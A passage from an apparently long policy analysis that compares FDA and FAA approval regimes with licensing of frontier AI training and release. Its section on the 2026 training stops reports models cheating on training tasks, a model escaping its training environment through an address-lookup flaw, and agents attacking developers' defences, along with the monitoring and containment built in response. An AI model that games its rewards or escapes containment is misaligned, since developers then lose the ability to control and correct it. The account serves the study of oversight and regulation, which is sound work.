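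Trust may have grown too slowly to appear in those numbers. The law also pushed many companies to set up research programmes with controlled trials for the first time, and doctors still rely on such trials to choose between treatments. Nobody has measured what the drug market would be worth today without that evidence, because every rich country eventually adopted similar rules. AI developers need this benefit less in the short term, since hundreds of millions of people already use their products without official approval. A licence could still help them sell to more cautious buyers, such as hospitals or banks.

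### User fees and their safety cost

By the late 1960s the FDA took about 27 months on average to approve a successful application, up from seven in 1962. Complaints continued for decades. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, under which companies pay for reviews and the FDA commits to deadlines in return. Meadows reports that the fees allowed the agency to increase its reviewing staff by 60%. By 2002 it was supposed to finish reviewing all new drug applications within ten months.

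Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues pointed out in *Assessing the Impacts of the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts* that a deadline for a review isn't a deadline for approval. The agency can meet its target by sending the application back with questions. Approvals still became faster. Congress's auditors found that the median time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001. Some of this drop would probably have happened without the fees, because review times were already falling.

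Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2005) estimated in *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* that faster approval, by giving patients earlier access to drugs, had saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. Their "extreme upper bound" on the harm from drugs submitted under the new system and later withdrawn for safety reasons was about 56,000 years of life lost. Philipson and Sun (2007), in *Is the Food and Drug Administration Safe and Effective?*, put the gain to society at $18 billion to $31 billion and the safety cost at no more than $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion.

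Both estimates of the harm may be too low. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker, Merck, withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it increased the risk of heart attacks. David Graham, an FDA scientist, and his colleagues estimated that it had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. Even at the lower figure, Vioxx alone would have taken more than 56,000 years of life if the cases shortened patients' lives by an average of eight months.

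Faster review may not have caused all of this harm. The strongest evidence against Vioxx came from trials that finished after its approval, so a few more months spent reviewing the original application might not have revealed the danger. The user-fee law probably did more good than harm, but the margin is less certain than the published figures suggest.

Deadlines may also affect how carefully officials work. The economist Mary Olson found that drugs reviewed faster tended to have more reports of serious side effects later. Daniel Carpenter, who later co-wrote *An FDA for AI?*, found that approvals clustered just before the deadline, and that those drugs were more likely to have safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed his data. If he was right, an AI agency with a strict deadline would need enough staff to finish reviews well before it, or it might rush its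 decisions on the most difficult applications.

### Why trials matter more than reviews

The FDA's review is a fairly small part of the time it takes to develop a drug. For drugs that entered human trials between 1995 and 2007, the economist Joseph DiMasi and his colleagues found an average of about 97 months between the first human trial and approval. Companies spent 81 of those months running trials and preparing their applications. The FDA's review took the other 16, or about a sixth.

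Much of the delay after 1962 also came before the review. Grabowski and his co-authors thought that the average time between spending money on research and selling the resulting drug had increased from about two and a half years in the early 1950s to eight years in the early 1970s. The FDA's approval time rose by 20 months over roughly the same period, which accounts for:

20 ÷ 66 ≈ 30% of the increase

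The remaining 70% includes trials that the FDA required and some that companies would have run anyway to protect their reputations or avoid lawsuits. Counting only the time an application spends with the agency therefore underestimates the effect of regulation, while counting all the testing time overestimates it.

The FDA's recent attempts to speed up approval have focused on its review of applications. In June 2025 it announced national priority vouchers, which promise selected companies a decision in one or two months instead of ten to twelve. The first approval under the scheme, in December 2025, was for Augmentin XR, an antibiotic the agency had first approved in 2002. A quick decision on a familiar drug is weak evidence of how safely the agency could review a new one at that speed. Even if it could do so safely, saving ten months would shorten the average time from first human trial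 to approval by only about a tenth.

Changing the trials themselves can save more time. Since 1992 a formal programme of "accelerated approval" has let the FDA approve drugs for serious diseases based on an early sign of benefit, such as a shrinking tumour, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. The company must then confirm the benefit while the drug is on sale. Patients get promising drugs years earlier, but some will take drugs that turn out not to help.

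A long review would matter much more to AI developers than to drug companies or reactor builders. Drug trials are slow because diseases and side effects take months or years to develop, whereas AI developers can run many tests of a model in days. A ten-month review adds only modestly to eight years of work on a drug, but Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 two months after Opus 5. But testing could also become the slowest stage for AI if a licence required evidence from months of limited public use.

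### Lighter rules for medical devices

The basic requirements for new drugs have applied to the whole industry since 1962, so it is hard to find a comparison group within the United States. Medical devices allow a better comparison, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some types and not others. It divides devices into three classes. A Class III device, such as a pacemaker, generally needs full approval based on clinical evidence, which cost an average of $75 million in a survey of mostly young companies. A Class II device usually needs only to be cleared as similar to one already on sale, which cost an average of $24 million in the same survey. For most Class I devices, a company only has to register its factory.

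Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, compared device types that the FDA moved to a lower class with similar types that it left alone. The reclassified types include daily-wear soft contact lenses, which the agency moved from Class III to Class II in 1994 after almost a decade of deliberation. Rogers found no sign that the two groups were diverging before the changes, which makes it more likely that the changes caused any later differences between them.

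In the 12 cases where the FDA moved a device type from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patents and submissions of new devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison group. Submissions jumped at once, perhaps because companies had finished products waiting. Patents rose more gradually, which suggests companies were also starting new research. The number of first-time entrants rose by 600%, though from a base of only about one firm per device type every ten years.

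These percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small, though the increases are still considerable. In *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*, a response to an earlier version of the study, Brookings Institution economist Fiedler calculates that each device type had about 15 more patents a year, from a base of eight, and 2.3 more new devices a year, from a base of half a device.

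Moving devices from Class II to Class I had a weaker effect on innovation. Patents rose by 62%, but the increase was not statistically significant in Rogers's preferred comparison. Prices for outpatient procedures using these devices fell by 32%.

Unexpectedly, reports of deaths and serious injuries did not rise significantly when devices moved from Class III to Class II, and they fell when devices moved from Class II to Class I. Rogers attributes part of the improvement to lawsuits. A company with a Class II device could often use its FDA clearance as a defence in court, but it lost that protection when the device moved to Class I, so it had more reason to make the device safe. This supports the case for liability, at least where a company can afford to pay for the harm it causes. The evidence on the riskier devices, which moved from Class III to Class II, is weaker because there were only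 12 cases, and a moderate increase in injuries could easily go unnoticed. Fiedler called those results mixed and somewhat noisy.

The FDA also chose devices whose risks it already understood. Rogers warns that relaxing the rules while people are still discovering how a device can fail may encourage innovation but increase the danger. New frontier models are at that stage. His findings are therefore a better argument for raising a compute threshold as older kinds of model prove harmless than for exempting the most capable models.

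### The Covid-19 vaccines

The fastest vaccine programmes of 2020 kept the large trials but stopped waiting for each stage to finish before starting the next. Chinese scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January. Moderna gave its first volunteer an experimental vaccine on 16 March and began a trial with 30,000 people on 27 July. Pfizer and its German partner BioNTech used a single trial plan that ran from the first small safety tests to a final stage with about 44,000 people, and that final stage also began on 27 July. Normally, a company might take a year or more to study the early results, raise money and plan the next trial.

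Manufacturing of the Covid-19 vaccines began before anyone knew whether they worked. In July 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer $1.95 billion for 100 million doses if the FDA authorised the vaccine. The government also paid for much of Moderna's development and ordered 100 million doses in August. If the trials had failed, the doses would have been thrown away and the companies or taxpayers would have lost the money.

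Even so, the FDA told companies in October to follow at least half of their trial participants for two months after the last dose before applying for emergency authorisation. Pfizer announced its first results on 9 November and applied on 20 November, so the rule delayed the application by at most 11 days. The agency authorised the vaccine three weeks later, on 11 December. Full approval, which required longer follow-up and more information about manufacturing, took until August 2021, but millions of people had received the vaccine by then.

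A clinical hold delayed another company much longer. AstraZeneca paused its trials on 6 September 2020 after a British volunteer developed a neurological illness. British regulators allowed the British trial to resume within a week, but the FDA kept the American trial on hold until 23 October. The company never obtained American authorisation, although Britain began using its vaccine in January 2021.

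Other drugs could not easily match the speed of the Covid vaccines in 2020. Scientists had studied related coronaviruses for years, governments spent billions of dollars, and the virus was spreading so quickly that the trials soon had enough infections to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups. The FDA also gave the vaccines priority over other work. But the vaccine programmes showed that an agency can require large trials and its own approval without making a company finish each step before starting the next.

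A frontier developer could use the same approach for some of its work. While an agency reviewed a finished model, the developer could build data centres, write software for customers and prepare data for the next training run. If the agency refused the licence, the developer would lose money, as Pfizer would have if its vaccine had failed. But keeping an unapproved model is riskier than keeping unapproved vaccine doses in a warehouse, where they harm nobody. A thief could copy the model, and a developer that used it to help design its successor would expose itself to the risks the agency was still assessing.

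## What FAA certification did to the pace of new aircraft and drones

Aircraft makers have long built and tested products at their own expense before knowing whether they may sell them, as the vaccine companies did in 2020. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets them fly prototypes for years, so certification delays commercial use much more than research. The delay varies widely. The FAA approved Boeing's original 737 eight months after its first flight, whereas Joby Aviation's electric air taxi still lacks approval about eight years after the company applied. For new kinds of aircraft, the lack of a suitable rule to review them under has often been a bigger obstacle than slow reviews.

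### Certificates, test flights and delegation

The FAA issues a type certificate for a plane's design, a production certificate for the factory and an airworthiness certificate for each finished plane. When the FAA approved Boeing's 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, it issued an amended type certificate and updated the record of what Boeing may produce, according to CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026).

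A prototype flies under an experimental certificate. The company may use it to do research, train crews or show that the design meets the rules, but may not carry passengers or freight for money. Test flights must normally take place over water or thinly populated land. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026) reports that the MAX 10 made nearly 1,000 test flights before its approval. An AI law could likewise let developers train and test models in a secure facility without full approval. The facility would need very strong security, because the Hugging Face breach began during a test.

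The FAA gives applicants some protection from the changing requirements that troubled reactor builders. An applicant normally has five years to certify a large airliner, or three years for most other aircraft, under the rules in force when it applied. If it takes longer, it may have to meet newer rules. The agency can also add special conditions for novel features that the existing rules don't cover.

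The manufacturer's own staff do much of the checking. The FAA has allowed this since the 1950s, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Delegation of Federal Aviation Administration Certification Authorities to Aviation Manufacturers* (2019). In 2005, on instructions from Congress, the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a whole company to act for it. An authorised company can approve parts of a design and issue airworthiness certificates for finished planes.

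Delegation saves the agency time, and a manufacturer's engineers usually know the aircraft best. But the Congressional Research Service's *Cockpit Automation, Flight Systems Complexity, and Aircraft Certification* points out a conflict, because their employer also wants to deliver the aircraft quickly. Congress was more worried about delay. In October 2018, less than four weeks before the first 737 MAX crash, it told the FAA to set targets for streamlining certification.

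### The 737 MAX

A company that modifies an old design must generally meet current safety rules, but the FAA allows exceptions for parts of the aircraft that the change doesn't affect, or where compliance would be impractical or add little to safety. A modified plane can also save airlines money on training, because pilots already know how to fly the earlier version.

Boeing had considered replacing the 737, a design from the 1960s. In December 2010 Airbus, its only large rival, announced a version of its A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in August 2011 with the 737 MAX, which put new engines on the old airframe. Certification rules made an update more attractive and affected how Boeing designed it. Boeing might well have chosen an update under different rules too, because a new design would have cost more and arrived years later.

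The new engines were larger and sat further forward, so they tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To make the plane handle like its predecessor, Boeing added software called MCAS that moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. In its final form, the software relied on a single sensor measuring the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. Boeing was determined to avoid simulator training for pilots, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each plane if its pilots needed it. At Boeing's request, the FAA agreed to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

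The FAA certified the MAX 8 in March 2017. On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the plane crashed, killing all 189 people on board. An internal FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet could have about 15 such crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency had told airlines to remind pilots how to respond, and it let the planes keep flying while Boeing changed the software. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in much the same way, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the fleet within days, and the FAA was among the last to act.

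The grounding of the Boeing 737 MAX lasted 20 months, and later inquiries questioned how the FAA handled amendments to existing designs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification*. A House investigation blamed a "culture of concealment" at Boeing for keeping critical details from the FAA, airlines and pilots (Congressional Research Service, 2020). It also found that the FAA had delegated much of the certification to Boeing and then supervised the project too little.

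If updates to an approved AI model received a lighter review than new models, a developer would likewise have good reason to call a new model an update. The 737 MAX also raises a problem for people who prefer stop orders to licences. After the first crash, the FAA had the power to ground the planes, a wreck to examine and its own estimate of the danger, but it did not ground them until after a second crash.

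### The reform law and Boeing's later delays

Congress tightened the process in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to disclose more about safety-critical systems, and the FAA must approve the company employees who act on the agency's behalf. The law also gave Boeing two years to certify its remaining MAX versions before they would need a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing missed the deadline, and in December 2022 Congress exempted those versions on condition that the company make other safety improvements.

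Boeing airliners used to win approval within about a year of their first flight:

| Aircraft | First flight | FAA approval | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 | April 1967 | December 1967 | 8 |
| 747 | February 1969 | December 1969 | 11 |
| 777 | June 1994 | April 1995 | 10 |
| 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 |
| 737 MAX 8 | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 |
| 737 MAX 10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | 64 |
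| 777-9 | January 2020 | None by late November 2026 | At least 82 |

The MAX 10 took almost five times as long as the MAX 8. It was the first airliner to go through the full requirements of the 2020 law, and the FAA made Boeing add an improved system for measuring the angle of the wing. Some of the delay had other causes, including Boeing's discovery that the engine's anti-ice system could overheat and damage the engine housing. Boeing asked for an exemption to get the smaller MAX 7 certified with the flaw, then withdrew the request after a panel blew off an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in January 2024.

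Airbus's A321XLR, also an update of an older design, first flew in June 2022 and won European approval 25 months later. That was slower than the MAX 8 but much faster than the MAX 10, which suggests that a large part of Boeing's delay came from its own engineering and its damaged relationship with the regulator.

Boeing's larger 777X has had even more engineering trouble, including engine durability problems and a fuselage that ripped open in a 2019 ground test. Bloomberg's *Boeing Shares Fall as Company Sees 777X Tests Spilling Into 2027* (September 2026) called the plane seven years late and reported that Boeing blamed the latest delay on an engine seal that still needed certification. Boeing was still planning deliveries for 2027, but Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (November 2026) said certification was heading for yet another delay. A more lenient agency might have let the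 plane into service sooner, but probably with some of these faults.

The delays were still expensive. When the FAA approved the MAX 10, more than 30 customers were waiting for 1,555 of the planes, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines to put Boeing's long-delayed 737 Max* (2026), and Boeing did not expect to deliver any before 2027.

The FAA still delegates certification work to manufacturers but supervises it more closely. Since September 2022, authorised manufacturers have had to investigate any claim that managers interfered with employees doing the agency's work, and report the result to the FAA. The agency took over issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022. Since September 2025, FAA and Boeing inspectors have done the final checks in alternate weeks, according to The Independent's *FAA restores Boeing's ability to certify Max jets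 for flight*.

### The collapse in small aircraft

American factories shipped 17,811 general aviation aircraft (civil aircraft other than airliners) in 1978, 4,266 in 1982 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engined planes in 1986, and Piper went bankrupt in 1991.

Certification is a poor explanation for the collapse in small-plane production. Most of the planes that factories stopped building already had type certificates, and Cessna needed no new one to keep making the 172, which dated from the 1950s. The steepest fall, from 1980 to 1982, coincided with a recession and very high interest rates. Small planes also last for decades, so buyers could choose from thousands of used ones.

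Manufacturers blamed lawsuits. Their annual product liability costs rose from about $24 million in the late 1970s to about $210 million in 1985. Spread over the planes shipped that year, the later figure comes to:

$210 million ÷ 2,029 ≈ $103,000 per plane

The equivalent in the late 1970s was less than $1,500. But much of that increase resulted from falling sales. Companies were being sued over planes they had sold years before, and had fewer new buyers to share the cost.

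In August 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers over small aircraft and parts more than 18 years old. Cessna had promised to resume production if the law passed, and it opened a new factory in Kansas in 1996. Industry shipments tripled to 2,816 by 2000. The strong economy of the late 1990s helped, but Cessna's decision is good evidence that liability had been holding production back. But shipments in 2000 were still only 16% of the 1978 figure, so lawsuits were far from the only cause of the decline.

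Certification may have mattered more by discouraging new designs that could have revived demand. The FAA has tried three times to make certification easier. In 2004 it created a light-sport category for two-seat planes, with a weight limit of 1,320 pounds for most of them. These planes need no type certificate. Instead, the manufacturer declares that they meet an industry standard. More than 100 models appeared within a decade, many from small European firms, but few sold well. Cessna's Skycatcher attracted about 1,000 orders before its price rose by more than a third. Cessna delivered fewer than 200 and scrapped the unsold planes.

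The FAA then rewrote the certification rules for small planes, replacing many detailed requirements with broader safety goals that companies could meet in different ways. Congress had wanted the new rules by December 2015, but they took effect in August 2017. Worldwide shipments of piston-engined planes rose from 1,019 in 2016 to 1,772 in 2024. Flight schools' need for trainers explains some of that growth, and many of the planes were long-established models, so the new rules probably contributed only modestly.

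In July 2025 the FAA expanded the light-sport category to cover much heavier planes with up to four seats, replacing the old weight limit with a limit on stalling speed. Manufacturers have been able to build under the new rules only since July 2026, so it is too early to judge the effect on sales. The earlier reforms suggest that lighter rules bring more designs to market fairly quickly, but that customers may not buy many of them.

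### Drones and the missing rules

Until 2016, most businesses that wanted to fly a drone needed an individual exemption from rules written for crewed aircraft. The FAA granted the first exemptions to film companies in September 2014 and had issued more than 5,000 by the time its rule for small drones took effect in August 2016. Under the rule, a business could fly a drone weighing less than 55 pounds, usually within sight and below 400 feet, once its pilot had passed a test. The drone needed no airworthiness certificate. By January 2018, owners had registered about 122,000 drones for purposes other than recreation. One exemption could cover several drones, so the figures are not directly comparable, but the general rule clearly let far more people fly.

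The old system also slowed research. Amazon asked in July 2014 for permission to test delivery drones outdoors. The FAA approved one prototype in March 2015, but an Amazon executive told senators that it was already obsolete and that the company was testing newer designs abroad. The FAA gave Amazon broader permission in April. A permit tied to a single version of an AI model could also be out of date by the time it was granted.

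In September 2022 the FAA issued its first type certificate for a delivery drone, the Matternet M2, after a review of about four years. But UPS had used Matternet's drones since 2019 to carry medical samples around a hospital campus in North Carolina, and other delivery companies operated under exemptions without a type certificate. Zipline had been delivering blood by drone in Rwanda since 2016.

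Long-distance delivery requires flights beyond the pilot's sight, and companies still need special permission for them. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) says this case-by-case system "greatly limited" commercial drone use. The FAA proposed a general rule in August 2025, almost a year after Congress's deadline for a proposal. President Trump wanted the final version by 1 February 2026, but the agency missed that date too. The statutory deadline was 7 December, and early that month the rule was still under White House review, where it had been since July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

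Some of the delay had a sensible purpose. AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* (2026) reported that more than half of the original comments concerned when crewed aircraft should give way to drones, and a mistake in that rule could cause a collision. Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, also said officials did not want to lock the industry into today's technology or protect incumbents. Zipline's chief executive, Keller Cliffton, warned at the same event that investors would stay away if they could not tell what the rules would be (FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules*). Both concerns would apply to AI. An agency that wrote detailed tests too early might have to rewrite them within months, but one that waited would leave developers unsure of the rules.

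### Electric air taxis

Joby applied in 2018 to certify an electric aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and cruises like a plane. The FAA at first planned to treat such aircraft as small planes with special conditions, but in 2022 it decided they belonged in a separate category. It did not publish final safety criteria for Joby's design until March 2024, more than five years after the application, so the company spent much of that time designing to standards that were still changing.

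Joby has finished the first three of five certification stages. By 30 October 2026 it had done 83% of its work on the fourth stage and the FAA had done 78%, according to Asianet Newsable's *JOBY Stock Rises After Hours On Q3 Revenue Beat* (2026). Eight months earlier the figures were 80% and 73%, according to Barchart's *As Joby Aviation Approaches FAA Certification, Should You Buy the eVTOL Stock* (2026). These small gains don't reflect all of Joby's progress, because the final stage overlaps with the fourth and Joby has begun tests that count towards certification. In July it had completed 20% of its final-stage work and the FAA 10%, according to The Motley Fool's *Joby Aviation Clears a Key Regulatory Hurdle and Could Be Worth Buying* (2026).

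Joby has kept developing its aircraft and preparing to build them while it waits for certification. It had 17 in production in November. A government pilot programme may also let it start limited operations in ten states before certification, and it has planned its first paying passenger flights for Dubai. But Joby expected to use about $400 million in cash in the second half of 2026. At that rate, another year without certification would cost about $800 million, which few startups could raise.

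China's regulator moved faster. It accepted EHang's application for a pilotless two-seater in January 2021 and certified the aircraft in October 2023, less than three years later. EHang's aircraft is slower and has a much shorter range, so the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two agencies. It still suggests that a regulator can approve a novel aircraft in much less than eight years if it settles the requirements early.

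### The supersonic ban

Certification lets a company win approval by producing evidence, but an operating rule can close a market however good the evidence is. In 1973 the FAA banned civil aircraft from flying faster than sound over the United States, after tests of sonic booms provoked a public backlash. According to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), researchers at the time could not identify a level of boom that people would accept, so the agency regulated speed instead of noise. Companies could get special authorisation for research flights in isolated areas, but not for passenger flights.

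It is hard to know how many aircraft the ban on supersonic flight over land prevented. Congress had already ended funding for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971. Concorde burned a lot of fuel, and only 14 ever flew for airlines, even though it mainly served Atlantic routes, where it could legally fly at full speed. But the ban ruled out supersonic service on routes such as New York to Los Angeles and removed much of the reason to develop a quieter plane. Research remained legal, but it had little appeal for a company that couldn't sell the result.

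In February 2025 a test aircraft from the startup Boom Supersonic flew faster than sound without a boom reaching the ground. It flew at a speed and height at which the atmosphere bends the boom upwards, a technique called Mach cutoff. In June 2025 Trump ordered the FAA to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land. The agency missed his deadline of 3 December 2025, according to National Law Review's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), but published a proposal in July 2026.

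The new rule would allow supersonic flight if the boom's pressure at ground level were no more than 0.11 pounds per square foot. Concorde's was about 1.9, more than 17 times the limit. An operator would have to show the FAA that it could meet the limit, but would not then need permission for each flight. Airlines would still have to wait, because the agency has yet to set noise standards for take-off and landing, and it expects no application for a type certificate on the basis of this rule alone. In March 2026 the House passed a bill to lift the ban, which was awaiting action in the Senate when Free Times' *FAA Moves to Lift 53-Year-Old Ban on Supersonic Flights Over Land* (2026) appeared in June.

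Research permits can be much quicker. Another startup, Hermeus, asked on 12 January 2026 to test an aircraft above the speed of sound, and its permission took effect on 9 April, according to the FAA (2026).

The speed limit, like a compute threshold, was an easily measured stand-in for the harm. It was reasonable in 1973, but the FAA took 53 years to propose a replacement. If an AI law fixed a threshold that only Congress could change, as S. 2938 would, an outdated number might last just as long.

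### Fatal accidents

Flying became far safer over the same period. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues calculated that airlines worldwide had about one passenger death for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977, and one for every 13.7 million from 2018 to 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, and the later figure includes the second MAX crash and most of the deaths in 2018. American airlines carried more than five times as many passengers in 2023 as in 1970, so strict approval did not prevent the industry from growing.

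Certification's share of the improvement is harder to establish, because jet engines became more reliable, pilots trained in better simulators, and investigators learned from each crash. Some important rules required airlines to add equipment to planes already in service, such as devices that warn pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Certification also does little about hazards outside the aircraft. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided over Washington and killed 67 people, the first crash of an American airliner since 2009 to kill more than one person.

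Homebuilt planes allow a rough comparison with aircraft that never needed a type certificate. Amateurs may build and fly their own under experimental certificates, often from a kit. In a 2012 study the National Transportation Safety Board found that these planes made up nearly 10% of the American general aviation fleet but had 21% of its fatal accidents in 2011. Per aircraft, their fatal accident rate was therefore higher by a factor of about:

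(21 ÷ 10) ÷ (79 ÷ 90) ≈ 2.4

Homebuilt planes also fly fewer hours on average, so the gap per hour flown is wider. Not all of the gap is due to the lack of certification, since many of the accidents happened on a plane's first flights or soon after someone bought it second-hand, when the pilot did not yet know how it handled.

Certification can also keep safety equipment out of older planes. Owners of homebuilt planes had been installing cheap electronic flight displays for more than a decade before the FAA first allowed one popular model in some certified Cessnas and Pipers in 2016. Until then, many owners of certified planes had kept mechanical instruments that were more likely to fail, because an approved replacement cost several times as much.

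## Which licence conditions would change training decisions

Depending on its conditions, an AI licence could stop training altogether or leave it unaffected, as FAA certification does with most aircraft research. Some of the stricter conditions have a precedent, because OpenAI and Anthropic halted parts of their own training several times in 2026.

### The test for a binding condition

A licence condition is binding if, without it, the developer would have started, scaled, continued or used a model differently. Suppose a condition requires six weeks of safety tests. It does not bind a developer that already tests for eight weeks, but it binds a rival that would have tested for two. It would bind the first developer too if that developer later wanted to cut its tests to four weeks to keep up with competitors.

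A licence condition can change a developer's training plans even if the agency never enforces it. For example, a developer might train a smaller model than it had planned, to stay under a compute threshold, without ever contacting the agency.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued in August that "pacing the frontier" means giving developers enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay (Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026)). A licence condition that required a 60-day wait would hold back every developer that would have moved sooner, including one whose model is already safe, while a safety standard would hold back developers only until they met it.

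### Serial and parallel review

Simple arithmetic shows how much more a review costs if the next training run has to wait for it. Let G be the number of days a developer takes to produce each generation of models, and D the number of days by which a review holds up the next run. Then:

pace with the review ÷ pace without it = G ÷ (G + D)

The figures below are illustrative and assume 180 days per generation.

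| Length of review | If the next run must wait | If the next run goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 45 days | 180 ÷ 225 = 80%, so progress is 20% slower | Each release comes 45 days later, at the old rate of progress |
| 300 days | 180 ÷ 480 = 37.5%, so progress is 62.5% slower | Each release comes 300 days later, at the old rate of progress |

Delays from serial review accumulate. Over eight generations, a 45-day serial review would delay a developer by a total of 360 days, while a parallel review of the same length would delay it by only 45.

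Parallel review works only if the agency has enough staff. If each developer submits a new model every 180 days and each review takes 300 days, the agency would usually have one or two models from each developer under review. If it could review only one at a time, it would approve a model every 300 days, and a queue would build up while training continued.

The review slows progress by only about 8% if the developer would have spent 30 of the 45 days on the same tests anyway and would have waited for them to finish before starting its next training run.

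A condition can also slow training without stopping it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of the inference it monitors (inference means running a model rather than adjusting its weights). With a fixed amount of computing power, a developer could then do about 83% as much of that inference (1 ÷ 1.2). The overhead varies considerably between workloads.

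### The training stops of 2026

Most of the stops affected reinforcement learning, which takes place in simulated settings called environments. The developers wrote the main accounts, which are OpenAI's August post and *Path to Astra* (2026), and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement on the September pause.

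| Developer and date | What stopped | How long | What ended it | What continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February | Progress on the Mythos Preview model, which had learned to cheat on tasks | Three days of training discarded | Changes to the environments | Training, from an earlier saved version |
| Anthropic, April | Changes to reinforcement learning environments | About a month | A rebuilt system and a new review process | Testing and repair of existing environments |
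| OpenAI, after the July breach | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks | Stronger isolation and wider monitoring | Other research and customer products |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | More than two weeks | New safety and security requirements | Smaller training runs and evaluations |
| Anthropic, August | Higher-risk environments for unreleased models | Several weeks, and longer for some | Software that detects and blocks escape attempts | Lower-risk reinforcement learning |
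| OpenAI, 20 September | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days | Repairs after AI agents attacked its defences | Use of its best hacking models to find weaknesses |

These stops were partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported in August that work on customer products was continuing. A licence could also stop some work and let the rest continue, as the FDA does with a partial clinical hold.

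In each case the developer chose the standard it had to meet before resuming. In the spring, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, took some researchers off pretraining and reinforcement learning, and set criteria that each team had to meet before returning to its usual job. Most teams had met them by early summer, but Anthropic had to stop some training again after the summer's incidents.

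OpenAI's experience is better evidence that a developer can resume too soon. It restarted its largest run on 28 August. On 20 September, a model exploited a mistake in the system that looks up internet addresses and escaped its closed training environment, according to a company statement carried by ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026). An agency might have insisted on more tests before the restart, but OpenAI had already attacked its own research environments in August to look for weaknesses, so an agency could have missed the same mistake.

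OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* explains that the company used its strongest models to test the new defences during the September pause. The models found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape. A licence condition that banned all use of a suspended model would have prevented this work, so such a condition would need an exception for safety research.

Anthropic later decided to delay pretraining of new frontier models by six weeks. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), the company said the decision was independent of any safety incident. If Anthropic waited six weeks before every generation, progress in the illustrative example would slow by about 19%, whereas a single wait would set it back only six weeks.

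All these stops were voluntary, so a licence that required exactly what OpenAI did in August would not have changed its decisions that month. It would have changed training decisions if it had required the same safeguards before the July breach, let someone other than OpenAI decide when training could resume, or applied to a rival that preferred to keep going. OpenAI describes its pause as a costly choice made without knowing whether other developers had comparable standards.

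### Nine conditions, strongest first

The table ranks nine conditions by how much each would probably change training if an agency enforced it. The order is a judgement, and careless drafting could make any of the stronger conditions useless.

| Condition | Decision it affects | Closest counterpart | Way around it | How a breach would show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Safety case before training continues | Whether to continue a run | Safety analysis that a reactor's owner submits to the NRC | Persuasive paperwork, or a narrow definition of a run | Training records with no current safety case |
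| 2. Approval of internal deployment, above all for AI research | Whether to use a model to build its successor | FDA control of drugs in human trials | Calling research routine coding | Usage logs, evaluators inside the company, whistleblowers |
| 3. Hold points during training | Whether to continue or scale up | NRC checks before a finished reactor starts | Moving the work to a separately named run | Saved versions of the model dated after the hold |
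| 4. Security required before a run | When and where to start | FAA limits on where prototypes may fly | Using a contractor with weaker security | Inspections and simulated attacks |
| 5. Permission to start a run | Whether to start, and at what size | NRC construction permit | Further training of an existing model, or training abroad | Chip, electricity and cloud records |
| 6. Suspension and revocation | Whether to continue any covered work | FDA clinical hold, or the FAA's grounding of a fleet | Lawsuits, or a transfer to another company | Computing that continues after the order |
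| 7. Approval before release | Whether to sell or publish a model | FDA drug approval, FAA type certificate | Internal use, or a series of small updates | Outsiders can see the product |
| 8. Financial cover for damage | How much risk to take | Liability insurance for reactors | A policy with wide exclusions | A missing or lapsed policy |
| 9. Reports and published plans | Usually none | Federal register of clinical trials | Vague promises that the developer can revise | Missed deadlines, though false reports are harder to spot |

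### Safety cases and hold points

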